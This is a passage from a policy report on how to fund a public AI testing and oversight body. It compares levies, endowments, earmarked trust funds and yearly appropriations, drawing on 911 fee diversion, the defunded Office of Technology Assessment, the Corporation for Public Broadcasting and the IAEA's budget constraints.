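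When a company that pays a share s of the levy leaves, everyone else's bill rises by a fraction s/(1 − s). If the company paid 1 percent, the other bills rise by about 1 percent, and nobody is likely to complain. If it paid half, they double.

The increase is smaller if the body's costs fall when there are fewer developers. Suppose 60 percent of its spending is fixed, covering work such as building tests and guarding a secure site, and 40 percent is proportional to the number of developers. If one of four developers leaves, costs fall from £100 million to £90 million, and the other three pay £30 million each, a rise of 20 percent. The fixed share is probably large, since building tests takes so much of the labor.

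Fast cost growth makes a company's departure harder on the others. If one of the four leaves in a year when costs also rise by 30 percent, each remaining company's bill rises by 73 percent, from £25 million to £43.3 million. The companies would see one large increase and might not care how much of it was due to a rival's exit.

Under a fixed charge or a percentage levy, the oversight body bears the loss instead. The other three companies pay what they paid before, and the body loses a quarter of its income. This gives each of the four some leverage, since a credible threat to move abroad, or to stop making models large enough to count, puts a quarter of its overseer's budget at risk.

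When two companies merge, their combined revenue stays the same, so a percentage levy on revenue raises as much as before. A flat charge per company brings in one payment fewer.

### How large a reserve needs to be

A reserve can cover a loss of income while the legislature or the regulator adjusts the levy. Ignoring interest, the reserve must equal the yearly shortfall multiplied by the number of years the adjustment takes. If a body that raises £100 million a year from four equal payers loses one of them, it is short £25 million a year. If a new law takes two years, the body needs a reserve of £50 million, or half a year's budget. Saving that much would take ten years at 5 percent of its original income a year, so a grant at the start would be faster.

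Reserves don't work nearly as well against growth, because the gap between income and costs widens every year. If the levy stays at £100 million and costs rise from that level by 2 percent a year, the gaps over the next three years are £2 million, £4 million and £6 million, about £12 million in total. At 30 percent they are £30 million, £69 million and £120 million, for a total of £219 million, more than two years of the levy's income. A fourth year would take the total to £404 million, and a reserve on that scale is in effect a small endowment that the body is spending down.

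### Which growth rates decide the ranking

The comparison depends on how fast costs grow, how fast the levy base grows, and the return on investments. The next table shows what share of its costs each structure could cover after five years. Each starts with £100 million, which the endowment gets by drawing 2.9 percent of a £3.5 billion fund that earns a 5 percent return.

| Structure | Costs grow 2 percent | Costs grow 9 percent | Costs grow 30 percent |
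|---|---|---|---|
| Flat cash charge | 91 percent | 65 percent | 27 percent |
| Endowment of £3.5 billion | 100 percent | 72 percent | 30 percent |
| Percentage levy, base grows 10 percent | 146 percent | 105 percent | 43 percent |
| Percentage levy, base grows 50 percent | 688 percent | 494 percent | 205 percent |
| Cost recovery, billed in advance | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |

If costs grow at 2 percent a year, almost any funding method can keep up, and an endowment has the advantage that nobody has to vote for it or bill for it again. If costs grow faster than investments, an endowment can pay the full budget only by spending its capital. A percentage levy then does well if the industry's revenue grows faster than the cost of overseeing it, an assumption that has to be tested against the evidence on levy proposals. If costs outgrow both investments and the industry, the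 only remaining options are cost recovery and funding from a willing legislature.

How long the fast growth lasts matters as much as how fast it is. Costs can't grow 30 percent a year forever, and an endowment can cover a burst of such growth if the government funds it in advance. If costs grow at 30 percent for five years and 2 percent from then on, a permanent endowment with a 5 percent return has to be about £11 billion, three times the original £3.5 billion. If the 30 percent growth lasts ten years, the endowment has to be about £33 billion. Nobody can say today whether the burst will last five years or ten, a difference of £22 billion. A levy doesn't require that prediction because its rate can be changed in year six.

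### Endowments with an end date

A government could instead endow an oversight body for a fixed term and let it spend everything. For n years the sum needed is

E = S × (1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)

The sum needed up front to fund a body for a fixed number of years is finite however fast its costs grow, even at rates that make a permanent endowment impossible. If costs grow at the same rate as the investment return, that sum is the first year's budget multiplied by the number of years. With a 5 percent return, funding ten years of a budget that starts at £100 million takes about £880 million if costs grow at 2 percent a year and £3.1 billion if they grow at 30 percent.

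A time-limited fund should also hold safer investments than a permanent endowment, because it can't wait for markets to recover. If the £3.1 billion ten-year fund lost a quarter of its value on its first day, it would pay for eight full years instead of ten. Safe bonds remove most of that risk at a modest cost. If they earned 3 percent instead of 5, the fund would have to be about £3.5 billion. A permanent endowment needs the higher returns because its price depends so heavily on the gap between r and g. With costs growing at 2 percent, the same switch to bonds would raise its price from £3.5 billion to £10.3 billion.

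Charitable foundations have argued for decades over whether to preserve their endowments or spend them down. American law has required them to distribute an average of 5 percent of their assets a year since a 1969 tax act, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Now or Forever* explains, and some donors go much further and spend everything in their lifetimes. Klausner (2003), in *When Time Isn’t Money*, describes how the Gates Foundation was paying out about 5 percent a year while researchers looked for an AIDS vaccine. Bill Gates had promised to fund the vaccine's distribution even if that used up the foundation's $24 billion. He planned to spend slowly until the money would do the most good.

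For AI oversight, the case for a fixed term rests on a guess that the coming decade matters more than later ones. Hansmann, writing about universities, gives a more general reason to favor the present, that an institution may become less useful over time through competition, internal decline or a change in technology. His argument seems stronger for an office that tests AI models, since its tests may be obsolete in a few years and a later government may prefer to give the job to another body.

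However, funding stops abruptly when a fixed term ends. A body whose costs had grown at 30 percent a year for ten years would spend £1.06 billion in its last year and have nothing for the next. Staff would start leaving well before then, and the government would have to find, all at once, an appropriation more than ten times the original budget. A levy that started small in the fifth or sixth year would make that step easier, and the government could base the rate on several years of actual costs.

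## Models and statistical studies of whether earmarked money stays earmarked

The levy calculations assume that whatever a levy raises reaches the overseer. But a legislature can openly pass a second law that sends the money elsewhere, or quietly offset it by cutting the overseer's ordinary funding. The theories explain why politicians would promise to earmark money and when they would keep that promise. The statistical studies cover lotteries, highways and emergency call centers, because no levy for AI oversight has run long enough to provide data.

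### Why legislatures earmark

Economists have usually advised against earmarking because a government that has promised its fuel taxes to roads can't move the money to hospitals when hospitals need it more. Buchanan (1963), in *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes*, responded from the taxpayer's point of view. In his model, voters pay for and use two public services. With a single general budget, they can choose only how much to spend in total, because someone else has fixed the split between the services.

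Suppose a voter wants £80 a year spent on roads and £20 on food inspection, but the treasury always splits its budget evenly. Spending £80 on roads then takes a budget of £160, which includes £60 more for inspection than the voter wants. If each service has its own tax, the voter can choose both amounts. Buchanan's argument predicts that earmarking will move spending on each service toward what voters want, and total spending may rise or fall. It explains little about broken earmarking promises, because it assumes that voters make all the decisions and so have no reason to break promises to themselves.

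Economists had hoped that governments would use pollution taxes to cut other taxes, but governments quite often tied the revenue to particular spending programs, as the United States does with its environmental trust funds. In *Political uncertainty and the earmarking of environmental taxes*, Brett and Keen (2000) argued that governments do this because they may lose elections. A government that cares about the environment may be replaced by one that doesn't, which could spend money in the general budget however it liked. Earmarking guards against this, but it leads to some wasteful spending in years when the money would do more good elsewhere.

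This argument depends mainly on the assumptions that the next government wants something different and that undoing the earmark would cause it some trouble, such as a public fight. If repeal were easy, the earmark would offer no protection. The argument implies that governments will be most eager to earmark when they expect to lose power to opponents with other priorities. That roughly describes a government that wants strong AI testing and doubts that the next one will.

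The Australian Productivity Commission used the same model to illustrate signaling. Politicians make a promise more believable when they give up control over money, so voters can learn from their willingness to earmark something about the program or the politicians behind it.

Even a government that never loses office can be tempted to break a promise, because the policy it announced may no longer be its best choice once people have acted on the announcement. Economists call this time inconsistency. In *Time Inconsistency in Environmental Policy*, Marsiliani and Renström (2000) modeled a two-period economy in which an elected decision-maker sets taxes, public services and pollution control. In their model, earmarking brought the economy only partway to the result that an unbreakable promise would have produced.

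Patashnik (2000), in *Putting Trust in the US Budget*, tested ideas like these against the history of the federal trust funds for Social Security, Medicare, highways, airports and toxic waste cleanup, and of two proposed funds, for energy security and lead abatement, that were never created. He found that officeholders had used trust funds mainly to reduce political uncertainty and bind distant successors. He treats a budget as a set of contracts in which the government's pledges are "not always" credible.

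Patashnik argues that such promises constrain later politicians but still leave them some choice, even though any legislature can repeal them. Trust funds gave their supporters a claim that sounded like a moral right, and often shielded programs from ordinary budget control. He concludes that they worked best when they drew on incentives politicians already had. Social Security, for example, has tens of millions of voters who believe they have paid for their pensions. An AI testing office would have no comparable group behind it, so his argument suggests that the same legal structure would protect it less.

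Patashnik also found trust funds to be a weak way to save. They made politicians honor long-term commitments without setting aside the economic resources to pay for them. Calling a fund a "trust fund" therefore may not produce anything like an endowment.

Earmarked taxes seem easier to raise. *Putting Trust in the US Budget* recounts that the federal government cut general taxes and expanded domestic programs between the mid-1940s and the late 1970s, while total revenue stayed at 18 to 19 percent of the economy. Payroll taxes for the big trust funds made up much of the difference. By 2012, trust funds accounted for about 40 percent of federal spending, according to the Congressional Research Service.

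Taxpayers may also watch a service more closely if they can see what they pay for it. Dhillon and Perroni (2000), in *Tax Earmarking and Grass-roots Accountability*, showed that earmarking gives consumers a greater stake in monitoring a service, provided that they can judge it for themselves. AI oversight would mostly lose this benefit because, although people can tell whether a road has potholes, hardly anyone outside the field can tell whether an evaluation of a model's hacking skills was any good. The companies paying an AI levy could judge the work, but they also have reasons to want it to be cheap.

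### Money that replaces other money

Money is fungible, meaning one pound can replace another, so a levy earmarked for an overseer may not increase its budget. Suppose an overseer receives £60 million a year from general taxation, and the government then creates a levy that raises £40 million a year for it. The treasury could cut its own contribution to £20 million and spend the £40 million it saved on something else. The overseer would spend all the levy money on oversight, as the law required, but its budget would still be £60 million.

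Researchers test whether earmarked money stays earmarked by estimating how much spending on a purpose rises for each extra dollar earmarked for it. If the earmark works perfectly, spending rises by a dollar. If the money is fully fungible, an earmarked dollar has the same effect as a dollar of any other revenue. For example, if a state puts 25 cents of every additional general dollar into schools, a fully fungible dollar of lottery revenue earmarked for schools would raise school spending by 25 cents.

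A treasury can offset a levy only by withdrawing ordinary funding it already provides. If it had been giving an overseer £60 million and the levy raises £100 million, it can withdraw at most £60 million, so the overseer gains at least £40 million. The guaranteed gain is the levy minus the ordinary funding that could be withdrawn, so a levy smaller than that funding guarantees no increase.

Funds with dedicated revenue commonly receive general revenue too. GAO's *Federal Trust Funds and Other Dedicated Funds* examined 13 such American funds and found that 11 of them did. These funds' total budgets therefore also depend on how much general revenue the legislature provides.

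Legislators who want to prevent substitution can write a non-supplant clause, which requires earmarked money to add to existing funding. Federal grants for American schools with many poor pupils carry one. A breach is hard to prove because an auditor has to know what the legislature would have spent without the grant. A simpler version forbids the ordinary contribution to fall below last year's level. An auditor can check that in minutes, but the rule doesn't require the contribution to rise with costs. If an overseer's costs rise by 30 percent, a treasury that would otherwise have raised its contribution from £60 million to £78 million can legally keep it at £60 million and leave the levy to cover the other £18 million.

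### Highways, schools and colleges

Dye and McGuire (1992), in *The Effect of Earmarked Revenues on the Level and Composition of Expenditures*, compared American states that earmarked different amounts for purposes such as schools and highways. An earmarked dollar raised spending on its purpose by much less than a dollar, and for some purposes the effect was hard to distinguish from zero. This comparison could mislead because states choose whether to earmark. If states that neglect their roads are the ones that earmark money for them, earmarks will look less effective than they are.

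Lotteries give a cleaner test, because their profits depend partly on how many tickets people buy. In *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures*, Evans and Zhang (2007) estimated from yearly state data that each dollar of lottery profit reserved for schools raised school spending by roughly 50 to 70 cents. That is more than full fungibility would predict, so the earmark had some effect, but the other 30 to 50 cents in effect went to other things.

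Following states over time controls for fixed differences between them, such as a long-standing preference for good schools. But a legislature may start a lottery in the same years it was going to spend more on schools anyway. If so, the true figure would be lower.

*Supplement or Supplant?* (Bell, Wehde and Stucky, 2020) examines lottery money earmarked for higher education. Earmarks were associated with a rise of about 5 percent in state funding for colleges, a much larger percentage rise in scholarships based on grades, and a fall of about 12 percent in grants based on financial need. An earmark can therefore increase funding for a sector while changing how the money is divided within it. If an AI safety body received a levy for evaluations, its research budget could shrink in the same way.

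### Emergency call fees

Almost every American state adds a small charge to phone bills to pay for 911, the emergency number. These fees resemble an AI levy more than lottery profits do, because they are compulsory and pay for a specialized safety service. A 2008 federal law lets states collect them on mobile and internet phone lines only if the money supports 911. It also requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telecommunications regulator, to report every year on states that spend the money on anything else, which the FCC calls diversion.

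| Year | Fees collected | Diverted | Share | Diverting jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $2.9 billion | $285.0 million | 9.70 percent | Six states and the US Virgin Islands |
| 2018 | More than $2.6 billion | $197.9 million | About 7.5 percent | Five states |
| 2022 | $3.85 billion | $205.4 million | 5.33 percent | Three states |
| 2023 | $4.03 billion | $215.7 million | 5.35 percent | Three states |

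The 2023 figures come from the FCC's *Sixteenth Annual Report to Congress* (2024), and the 2022 figures from its *15th Annual 911 Fee Report* (2023). The commission changed its definition of diversion in 2021, so the early and late years aren't strictly comparable. Still, in 2023 about 95% of 911 fee revenue stayed with its legally designated purpose, and the commission identified no diversion in 47 of the 50 states.

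Diversion is rare, but states that start tend to continue. New York, New Jersey and Nevada appear in every row of the table. New York and New Jersey also diverted money in 2016, when New York sent no report and the FCC established New York's diversion from public records. In 2017, New York, New Jersey and Rhode Island accounted for 97 percent of the money diverted. States can stop, since Rhode Island and West Virginia were on the list for 2018 but had left it by 2022.

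New York's diversion is permanent because the legislature wrote it into the tax code. *The 411 on New York's 911 Skim*, by the fiscally conservative think tank Empire Center, reports that state law sends 50 cents of the $1.20 monthly surcharge on each mobile phone to the general fund. Between fiscal 2010 and 2024, the general fund received $1.3 billion of the $3.1 billion raised. Part of the rest pays for the state police and for first responders' radio systems. The law reserves only $10 million a year for 911 itself, less than 5 percent of the surcharge's revenue over the period.

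The size of the diversion depends on what one counts. An FCC commissioner put New York's at $170.9 million for 2017, about twice the Empire Center's estimate of what went to the general fund that year. The commissioner's figure is higher because the FCC also counts public safety spending unrelated to 911.

New Jersey diverted 911 fees for a more ordinary reason, to fill holes in the budgets of two other departments. In 2017 it collected nearly $122 million and spent about a quarter of it on the 911 system, according to WHYY's *As it eyes fee hike, N.J. spends most of what it collects*. The rest went to those departments, and the state was considering a higher fee at the time.

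### Why the federal rules didn't stop it

New York defends its charge by calling it a "public safety communications surcharge" and arguing that federal authority covers only fees specifically designated for 911. Under the 2008 law, the commission compared a state's spending with the purpose the state itself had specified, which encouraged states to specify vague purposes. Congress changed the test in 2020. The commission now accepts only spending on 911 services and the running costs of emergency call centers, although a state with a broader public safety fee can qualify for a safe harbor if it meets certain conditions.

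The penalty is also weak. The commission can't fine a state or recover the money. According to the Empire Center, the only real sanction is the loss of federal grants for modernizing call centers. The government awarded $109 million of those grants nationwide in 2019. New York has about 6 percent of the American population, so its proportional share would have been around $6.5 million, but the state took more than $100 million from its surcharge in fiscal 2020. Congress created a 911 Strike Force in 2020 to study, among other things, whether criminal penalties would work better.

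The counts probably understate the problem, because they rely mostly on states' own reports. Virginia couldn't provide data on two of its 911 taxes, so the commission made no finding on them. Eight states had no power to check whether phone companies were handing over everything they owed, and only 13 of the states with that power used it in 2023. A levy on AI developers' revenue or computing power would need stronger audit powers, because a developer's computing use is much harder to verify from outside than a phone company's number of customers.

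The commission's method also misses substitution. A state that spends every fee dollar on 911 but cuts its general funding for 911 by the same amount counts as fully compliant. The 95 cents in the 911 figures and the 50 to 70 cents in the lottery study therefore don't conflict, because the first measures open diversion and the second measures substitution. Substitution looks common, unlike open diversion, and is harder to detect because finding it takes statistical analysis.

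Earmarked money can also fall short without being diverted. *Pa. Counties Face Rising Emergency Costs* (Pérez-Carrillo, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania raised its 911 surcharge in 2023 but left it unchanged in its 2026 budget while costs kept rising, so the counties that run the call centers had to pay the difference. The surcharge is a fixed cash charge like the one in the levy arithmetic, which falls behind as costs rise.

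Many states told the FCC that underfunding had worsened service, left call centers short of staff and delayed the move to digital systems. National spending on that move rose half a percent, from $532.5 million in 2023 to $535.1 million in 2024, according to the FCC's *Second Report and Order and Second Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). New York's 911 coordinators estimated that the state's upgrade would cost $2 billion over ten years. The $113 million that went to the state's general fund in fiscal 2024 would have covered more than half of the average annual cost.

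### What carries over to a small technical regulator

Most statistical studies of fee-funded regulators concern drug review, and they deal more with the speed and safety of decisions than with whether fees keep a budget stable. The FCC's finances suggest that fees don't necessarily do so. For fiscal 2025 the commission had to collect $390.1 million in fees from the companies it regulates, as Radio World's *FCC Rejects Regulatory Categories for Big Tech* explains, and that sum equaled its yearly appropriation. Because Congress chooses the budget and the fees are set to match, they don't protect the commission from the yearly vote.

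If an AI overseer were funded partly by taxes and partly by a levy, the legislature would probably replace some of the tax money with levy money. At the rate Evans and Zhang found for schools, a £40 million levy on top of £60 million in ordinary funding would bring the total to between £80 million and £88 million, not £100 million. That is a rough guide, because lottery money is a small part of school budgets, so a legislature always has ordinary money to withdraw. A levy could easily be larger than an AI overseer's whole existing budget. In that case the legislature could withdraw no more than that budget, and the greater danger is a law that caps what the overseer may spend or sends the surplus elsewhere.

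Being small does little to protect an earmarked fund. That $113 million from phone customers was less than 0.1 percent of New York's state budget, which was over $200 billion, and the state kept taking the money. Call centers also had counties and emergency workers lobbying for them, which an AI testing office wouldn't have.

The people paying would be different too. New York's diversion costs a family of four $24 a year, too little for most people to notice. A frontier developer paying £25 million would certainly notice if the money went elsewhere, and might sue or lobby to get it back. But a company that wants less oversight could be content with the diversion, and might prefer to cite it in a campaign to abolish the levy.

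Nearly all American states also have to balance their budgets, so a recession tempts them to divert earmarked money. Congress and the British Parliament can borrow instead, so they should take money from a national AI fund less often. But each year a federal regulator names every state that diverts money, and a few states have stopped. Congress and Parliament have no such regulator above them.

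## Technical agencies that lived on yearly budgets

An agency on yearly appropriations runs the risk that the legislature votes too little, takes back what it voted, or misses its own deadline, but it has no earmark for the legislature to break. The table covers four bodies that faced these risks for decades. Three are American, and the fourth, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gets its money from about 180 governments, most of which pay from their own yearly budgets.

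| Body | Earlier budget | Later budget | Average growth per year, including inflation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | $2 million (fiscal 1974) | $21.3 million (fiscal 1995) | 12 percent | Funding ended in fiscal 1996 |
| Corporation for Public Broadcasting | $445 million (fiscal 2014) | $535 million (fiscal 2025) | 1.7 percent | Dissolved in 2026 |
| IAEA, nuclear verification only | €131 million (2014) | €171.4 million (2026) | 2.3 percent | Operating, short of cash |
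| National Transportation Safety Board | $98 million (fiscal 2010) | $140 million (fiscal 2024) | 2.6 percent | Operating |

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 because members felt they couldn't question the executive branch's experts on equal terms. It is the closest American precedent for a small public body that assesses new technology, though it only gave advice. The law barred it from running laboratories or test facilities, so it never had to buy the expensive things an AI testing body needs. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party, oversaw it. Over two decades it produced about 750 assessments and shorter papers.

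The Office of Technology Assessment did well under yearly budget votes for a long time. In 2019 prices, its budget grew from $8.6 million in fiscal 1974 to a peak of $35.1 million in fiscal 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. That is about 8 percent a year above inflation for 18 years, although this overstates the growth because fiscal 1974 was a start-up year.

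Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink government, beginning with Congress's own staff. The Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the Office of Technology Assessment's duties, as *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* recounts. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on the legislative budget, conceded on the House floor that the office had done a good job and employed solid professionals, but he thought other agencies did much the same work.

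Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, employed auditors and accountants rather than scientists, and that the other agencies were themselves facing cuts. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed a compromise that would have cut the Office of Technology Assessment's budget from $22 million to $15 million and moved its analysts into the Congressional Research Service. Senate appropriators objected that a merger would harm the Service, and the transfer never became law. Congress gave the office $3.6 million to shut down.

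Older complaints about the office made this easier. Its reports could take 18 months or more, and some arrived after Congress had decided. In the 1980s the office had doubted that the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield, would work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the office of political bias, and Senator Jesse Helms called its work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, said the office had simply seen that the technology wouldn't work as claimed. An AI testing body will face similar disputes whenever it finds fault with a system that a president or a large company has praised.

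The savings were tiny. The office cost less than two-thousandths of 1 percent of federal spending, which was about $1.5 trillion in 1995.

The loss is harder to put in dollars, but Congress tried for years to replace what it had lost. It had GAO try a technology assessment in 2002, with a budget of up to $500,000, and GAO completed 16 by 2019. That year GAO opened a dedicated science and technology office and planned to increase its analysts from 49 to 140. The old office had a legal limit of 143 staff in its last decade. Congress thus took about 25 years to plan a replacement of roughly the same size, and less technical advice was available in the meantime.

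Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office is still authorized. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the final bill provided nothing.

### The Corporation for Public Broadcasting

Congress set up the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 as a private nonprofit to pass federal money to local television and radio stations. Congress later began appropriating the money two years ahead, so that members angry about a program couldn't punish the stations in the same year's budget.

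The design worked for decades. President Trump proposed ending the funding in every budget of his first term, but Congress kept providing it. In 2025 he instead requested a rescission, which needs only a simple majority in each house, as TheWrap's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting Votes to Dissolve After Trump Administration Defunding* noted. An ordinary appropriations bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, which in practice means votes from both parties. The rescission let one party cancel money that both had agreed to spend, and the Senate passed it by 51 votes to 48.

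President Trump signed the rescission on July 24, 2025, and on July 31 the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill with no money for the corporation in the coming year. The corporation announced its closure the next day. Poynter (2025) reported that it was entirely federally funded and would run out of money on September 30. Despite its two years of advance funding, the corporation had less than ten weeks between the signing and that date.

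In January 2026 the board voted to dissolve the corporation. It feared that an organization without funds would be open to political misuse and lawsuits, according to The Desk's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting disbands after Congress pulls funding* (2026), which also described layoffs and budget crises at stations across the country. The national networks, NPR and PBS, had other income and kept broadcasting. Nieman Reports' *With Cuts to Federal Funding, How Will Public Media in the U.S.* explained that Congress could not cut the networks' money directly, so it cut the corporation's funding, which supported the roughly 1,500 stations that buy their programs.

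Conservatives had targeted public broadcasting for most of its life. An AI testing office has no such history, so its risk of a similar attack is probably lower. But the same legal route is open against any agency whose money is still in the Treasury. The corporation kept the money it had already received and lost only what Congress had promised.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA's inspectorate has grown too slowly, though nobody has tried to abolish it. The agency uses inspections, cameras and measurements to check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, and treaties oblige it to apply these safeguards to each new plant in most of the world. Member governments approve the regular budget together and share its cost according to ability to pay.

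In the 1980s a group of the largest contributors, mostly Western, began to insist on zero real growth, meaning that a budget may rise only with inflation. They later pressed for zero nominal growth, meaning no rise at all. Carlson and Tilemann (2026) point out in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* that the group applied these limits to UN bodies generally, whatever their roles. Meanwhile, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by 24 percent from 2010 and the number of facilities by 12 percent, according to the IAEA's undated page *Safeguards in practice*.

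Members have not always followed even the inflation rule. In 2022 the agency calculated that it needed 11.6 percent more for 2023 to keep up with inflation, but members approved 6.6 percent, which cut the budget's purchasing power by more than 4 percent, according to Mayhew and Kirsten's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023). For 2026 and 2027 the agency again proposed an inflation-only rise. Members instead kept the regular budget at its 2025 level of €442.1 million, 3.8 percent a year below the proposal, according to the IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025).

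The IAEA's verification budget grew by 25 percent between 2014 and 2023, or 2.5 percent a year. If an AI oversight body's budget initially covered all its costs and grew at the same rate, while those costs grew by 9 percent a year, the low end of the earlier estimates, it could pay for 58 percent of its work after nine years.

The agency has coped partly by changing how it works. It inspects less often in countries where it has concluded that all nuclear material is in peaceful use, and it has cameras and sensors that send data to Vienna. These changes are the best argument for a tight budget, since an agency with plenty of money might never have made them. But such savings depend on having places where it is safe to check less, and AI testers may not have any. A new model from a developer with a good record can still have a dangerous ability that the last one lacked.

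Donations fill the rest of the gap, including about €188 million of the activities planned for 2026 that have no regular funding. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024) found that the United States gave $105 million to the regular budget in 2022 and another $31 million in cash and other help to the safeguards program. Carlson and Tilemann warn that donors can gain disproportionate influence over what the agency does.

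One rule limits the damage by requiring the regular budget to pay for inspections, while allowing donations to support research, equipment development and training. An AI oversight body could likewise accept donated computing power for research but pay for every model evaluation out of public funds.

Politics among the members also makes the shortfall expensive to fix. Poorer countries, which joined mainly for help with nuclear medicine, farming and energy, have insisted that spending on technical cooperation keep pace with spending on safeguards, so more money for inspectors tends to require a matching sum for technical cooperation. In 1998 GAO asked the State Department to reconsider both that balance and American support for zero budget growth. The State Department did the review, and the government decided not to exempt the IAEA from its zero-growth policy.

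An agency can also run short of cash after its budget is approved. In June 2026 the IAEA had only enough money to operate until mid-August, and more than half its members hadn't paid their dues for the year, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The United States and China, which together owe 45 percent of the budget, were both late. The only penalty is that members more than two years behind lose their voting rights, so a large contributor can keep the agency short of money for a long time without being penalized. The director general gave a similar warning in 2023, when he didn't know whether he could pay salaries a month later.

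The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has the same problem. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because of American arrears, and might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. An international AI testing body funded by dues would also be vulnerable to arrears from the start, and would probably have the same two largest contributors.

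### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and serious accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and water. It has about 400 staff, takes no fees from airlines and can't fine anyone. It publishes its findings and recommends changes, which regulators and companies can reject.

Congress has funded the National Transportation Safety Board every year since 1967. Its appropriation rose by 43 percent between fiscal 2010 and 2024, about as much as consumer prices, so like the IAEA's budget, it barely grew in real terms. But the board's workload is steadier than the IAEA's, and flying has become safer since the board was created.

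Congress has also given the board extra money when it needed it. After three airline crashes in 1996 and early 1997, including the loss of TWA Flight 800 off Long Island, Congress approved about $30 million in emergency funding, at a time when the board's ordinary budget was little more than $40 million. Investigators had to raise a Boeing 747 from the sea floor, which no budget request written two years earlier could have allowed for.

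The National Transportation Safety Board has probably lasted because everybody can see when it is needed. After a crash, the public and the victims' families want to know the cause, and so do the airlines, since passengers avoid planes they think are unsafe. The Office of Technology Assessment had readers, but no comparable event ever made members of Congress regret its absence.

By that reasoning, an AI oversight body that only tests models before release is in a weaker position, because nothing happens when it does its job well. One that also investigates AI incidents would have a public task that appropriators could understand, so its budget might be safer. But investigating visible accidents could draw money and people away from the duller work of building tests.

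### What a shutdown does to a testing agency

When Congress passes neither a budget nor a stopgap, the Antideficiency Act bars agencies from spending money they don't have. They must send staff home, except for people whose work protects life or property. The US government went without appropriations for 43 days, from October 1 to November 12, 2025.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the US center, sent most of its staff home. Little of a standards agency's work fits the exception, because no one is in immediate danger if a committee on measurement methods doesn't meet, and an AI evaluation is hard to defend as urgent before anyone knows what it will find. AI companies keep working during a shutdown. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Haiku 4.5, two weeks into this one.

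A 43-day shutdown takes up 12 percent of a year. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, it grows by about 15 percent in that time. The government still has to pay its employees for the weeks when they did no testing, because a 2019 law promises them back pay. Contractors have no such promise, and an office that relies on them for specialist work may lose them to other jobs.

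The transportation board could argue for the exception more easily. When a UPS cargo plane crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, on November 4, 2025, the board sent 28 people to the scene, with their pay delayed. But during the 35-day shutdown of 2018 and 2019, it sent no investigators to about twenty accidents that it would normally have attended, and some of the evidence at those sites was gone by the time the board reopened.

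The Patent and Trademark Office stayed open during the 2025 shutdown by drawing on a reserve of fees that inventors had already paid. The standards institute belongs to the same department and faced the same lapse in funding; the difference was that the patent office had money in hand. A testing office wouldn't need to charge fees to get this protection. Congress could let it keep part of each appropriation for later years, and a reserve of two months' spending would have covered the whole shutdown.

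This problem is largely American. In Britain, Parliament approves money in advance for the first months of each financial year, and a government that couldn't get its spending through the House of Commons would fall. The British institute can lose funding in other ways, but it is very unlikely to close for six weeks because politicians missed a budget deadline.

### How well the case for yearly votes holds up

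Supporters of annual appropriations make three arguments for them. The first is that elected politicians should control what public bodies do, and that a body nobody can defund may continue for decades after it stops being useful. The Office of Technology Assessment is a fair example of that control, because Packard and his colleagues had won an election and said what they would cut before they defunded it.

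But this kind of control should include correcting an agency's faults. Members had complained since the 1970s that the reports were slow or duplicated other work, and Congress could have tied money to faster reports or accepted Houghton's proposal for a smaller office. It voted on the budget 20 times, and most of those times it raised the budget without making such changes, before finally closing the office. The public broadcasters' case is worse in this respect, because the rescission undid a choice that an earlier Congress had made by the ordinary procedure, with votes from both parties.

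Public funding does better at keeping agencies independent of industry. No airline can threaten the transportation board's budget by moving abroad, and no missile contractor could have withheld the Office of Technology Assessment's salaries. But a publicly funded agency can depend on a few governments as much as an industry-funded one depends on a few companies. In the levy arithmetic, an overseer funded equally by four developers could lose a quarter of its income if one left. The United States and China can delay almost half of the IAEA's income by paying late.

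The strongest of the three claims is that budgets can rise quickly after a shock. The crash money of 1997 is one example, and the British institute's extra £120 million may be another. The IAEA's budget rose faster than inflation after the Chernobyl disaster, and six months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, its governors created a fund for protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage, but they made contributions voluntary. Some members said at the time that nuclear security would eventually need predictable money from regular dues, and two decades later the members still hadn't agreed to provide it. Shocks bring in money for the emergency that people have just seen, so an AI oversight body would probably get its largest increases after the failure it was supposed to prevent.

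These four cases don't show how often any of this happens, because they are the ones people remember, and closures are more memorable than uneventful decades. The standards institute has been funded mainly by yearly votes since 1901 and has survived every attempt to shrink it. Most small technical agencies probably survive too, but they seldom get lasting growth, and an agency whose work grows 9 percent a year or more can fail even if no one votes to close it.

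## Trust funds that ran out or were used for other purposes

A dedicated tax is supposed to spare a program from yearly funding votes like the one that closed the Office of Technology Assessment. Seven of the eight funds below still got into trouble. Three couldn't cover their costs, two collected billions that the government never spent, one relied on income that varied widely, and one had its reserve taken by a finance minister. The eighth, which compensates people injured by vaccines, has a large balance.

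Most of these funds pay for roads, cleanups or benefits and handle far more money than any AI testing office. A fund of any size could have the same design faults, but Congress may not rescue a fund for AI testing, because it has more reason to save a highway program than a laboratory.

### A fuel tax fixed in cents

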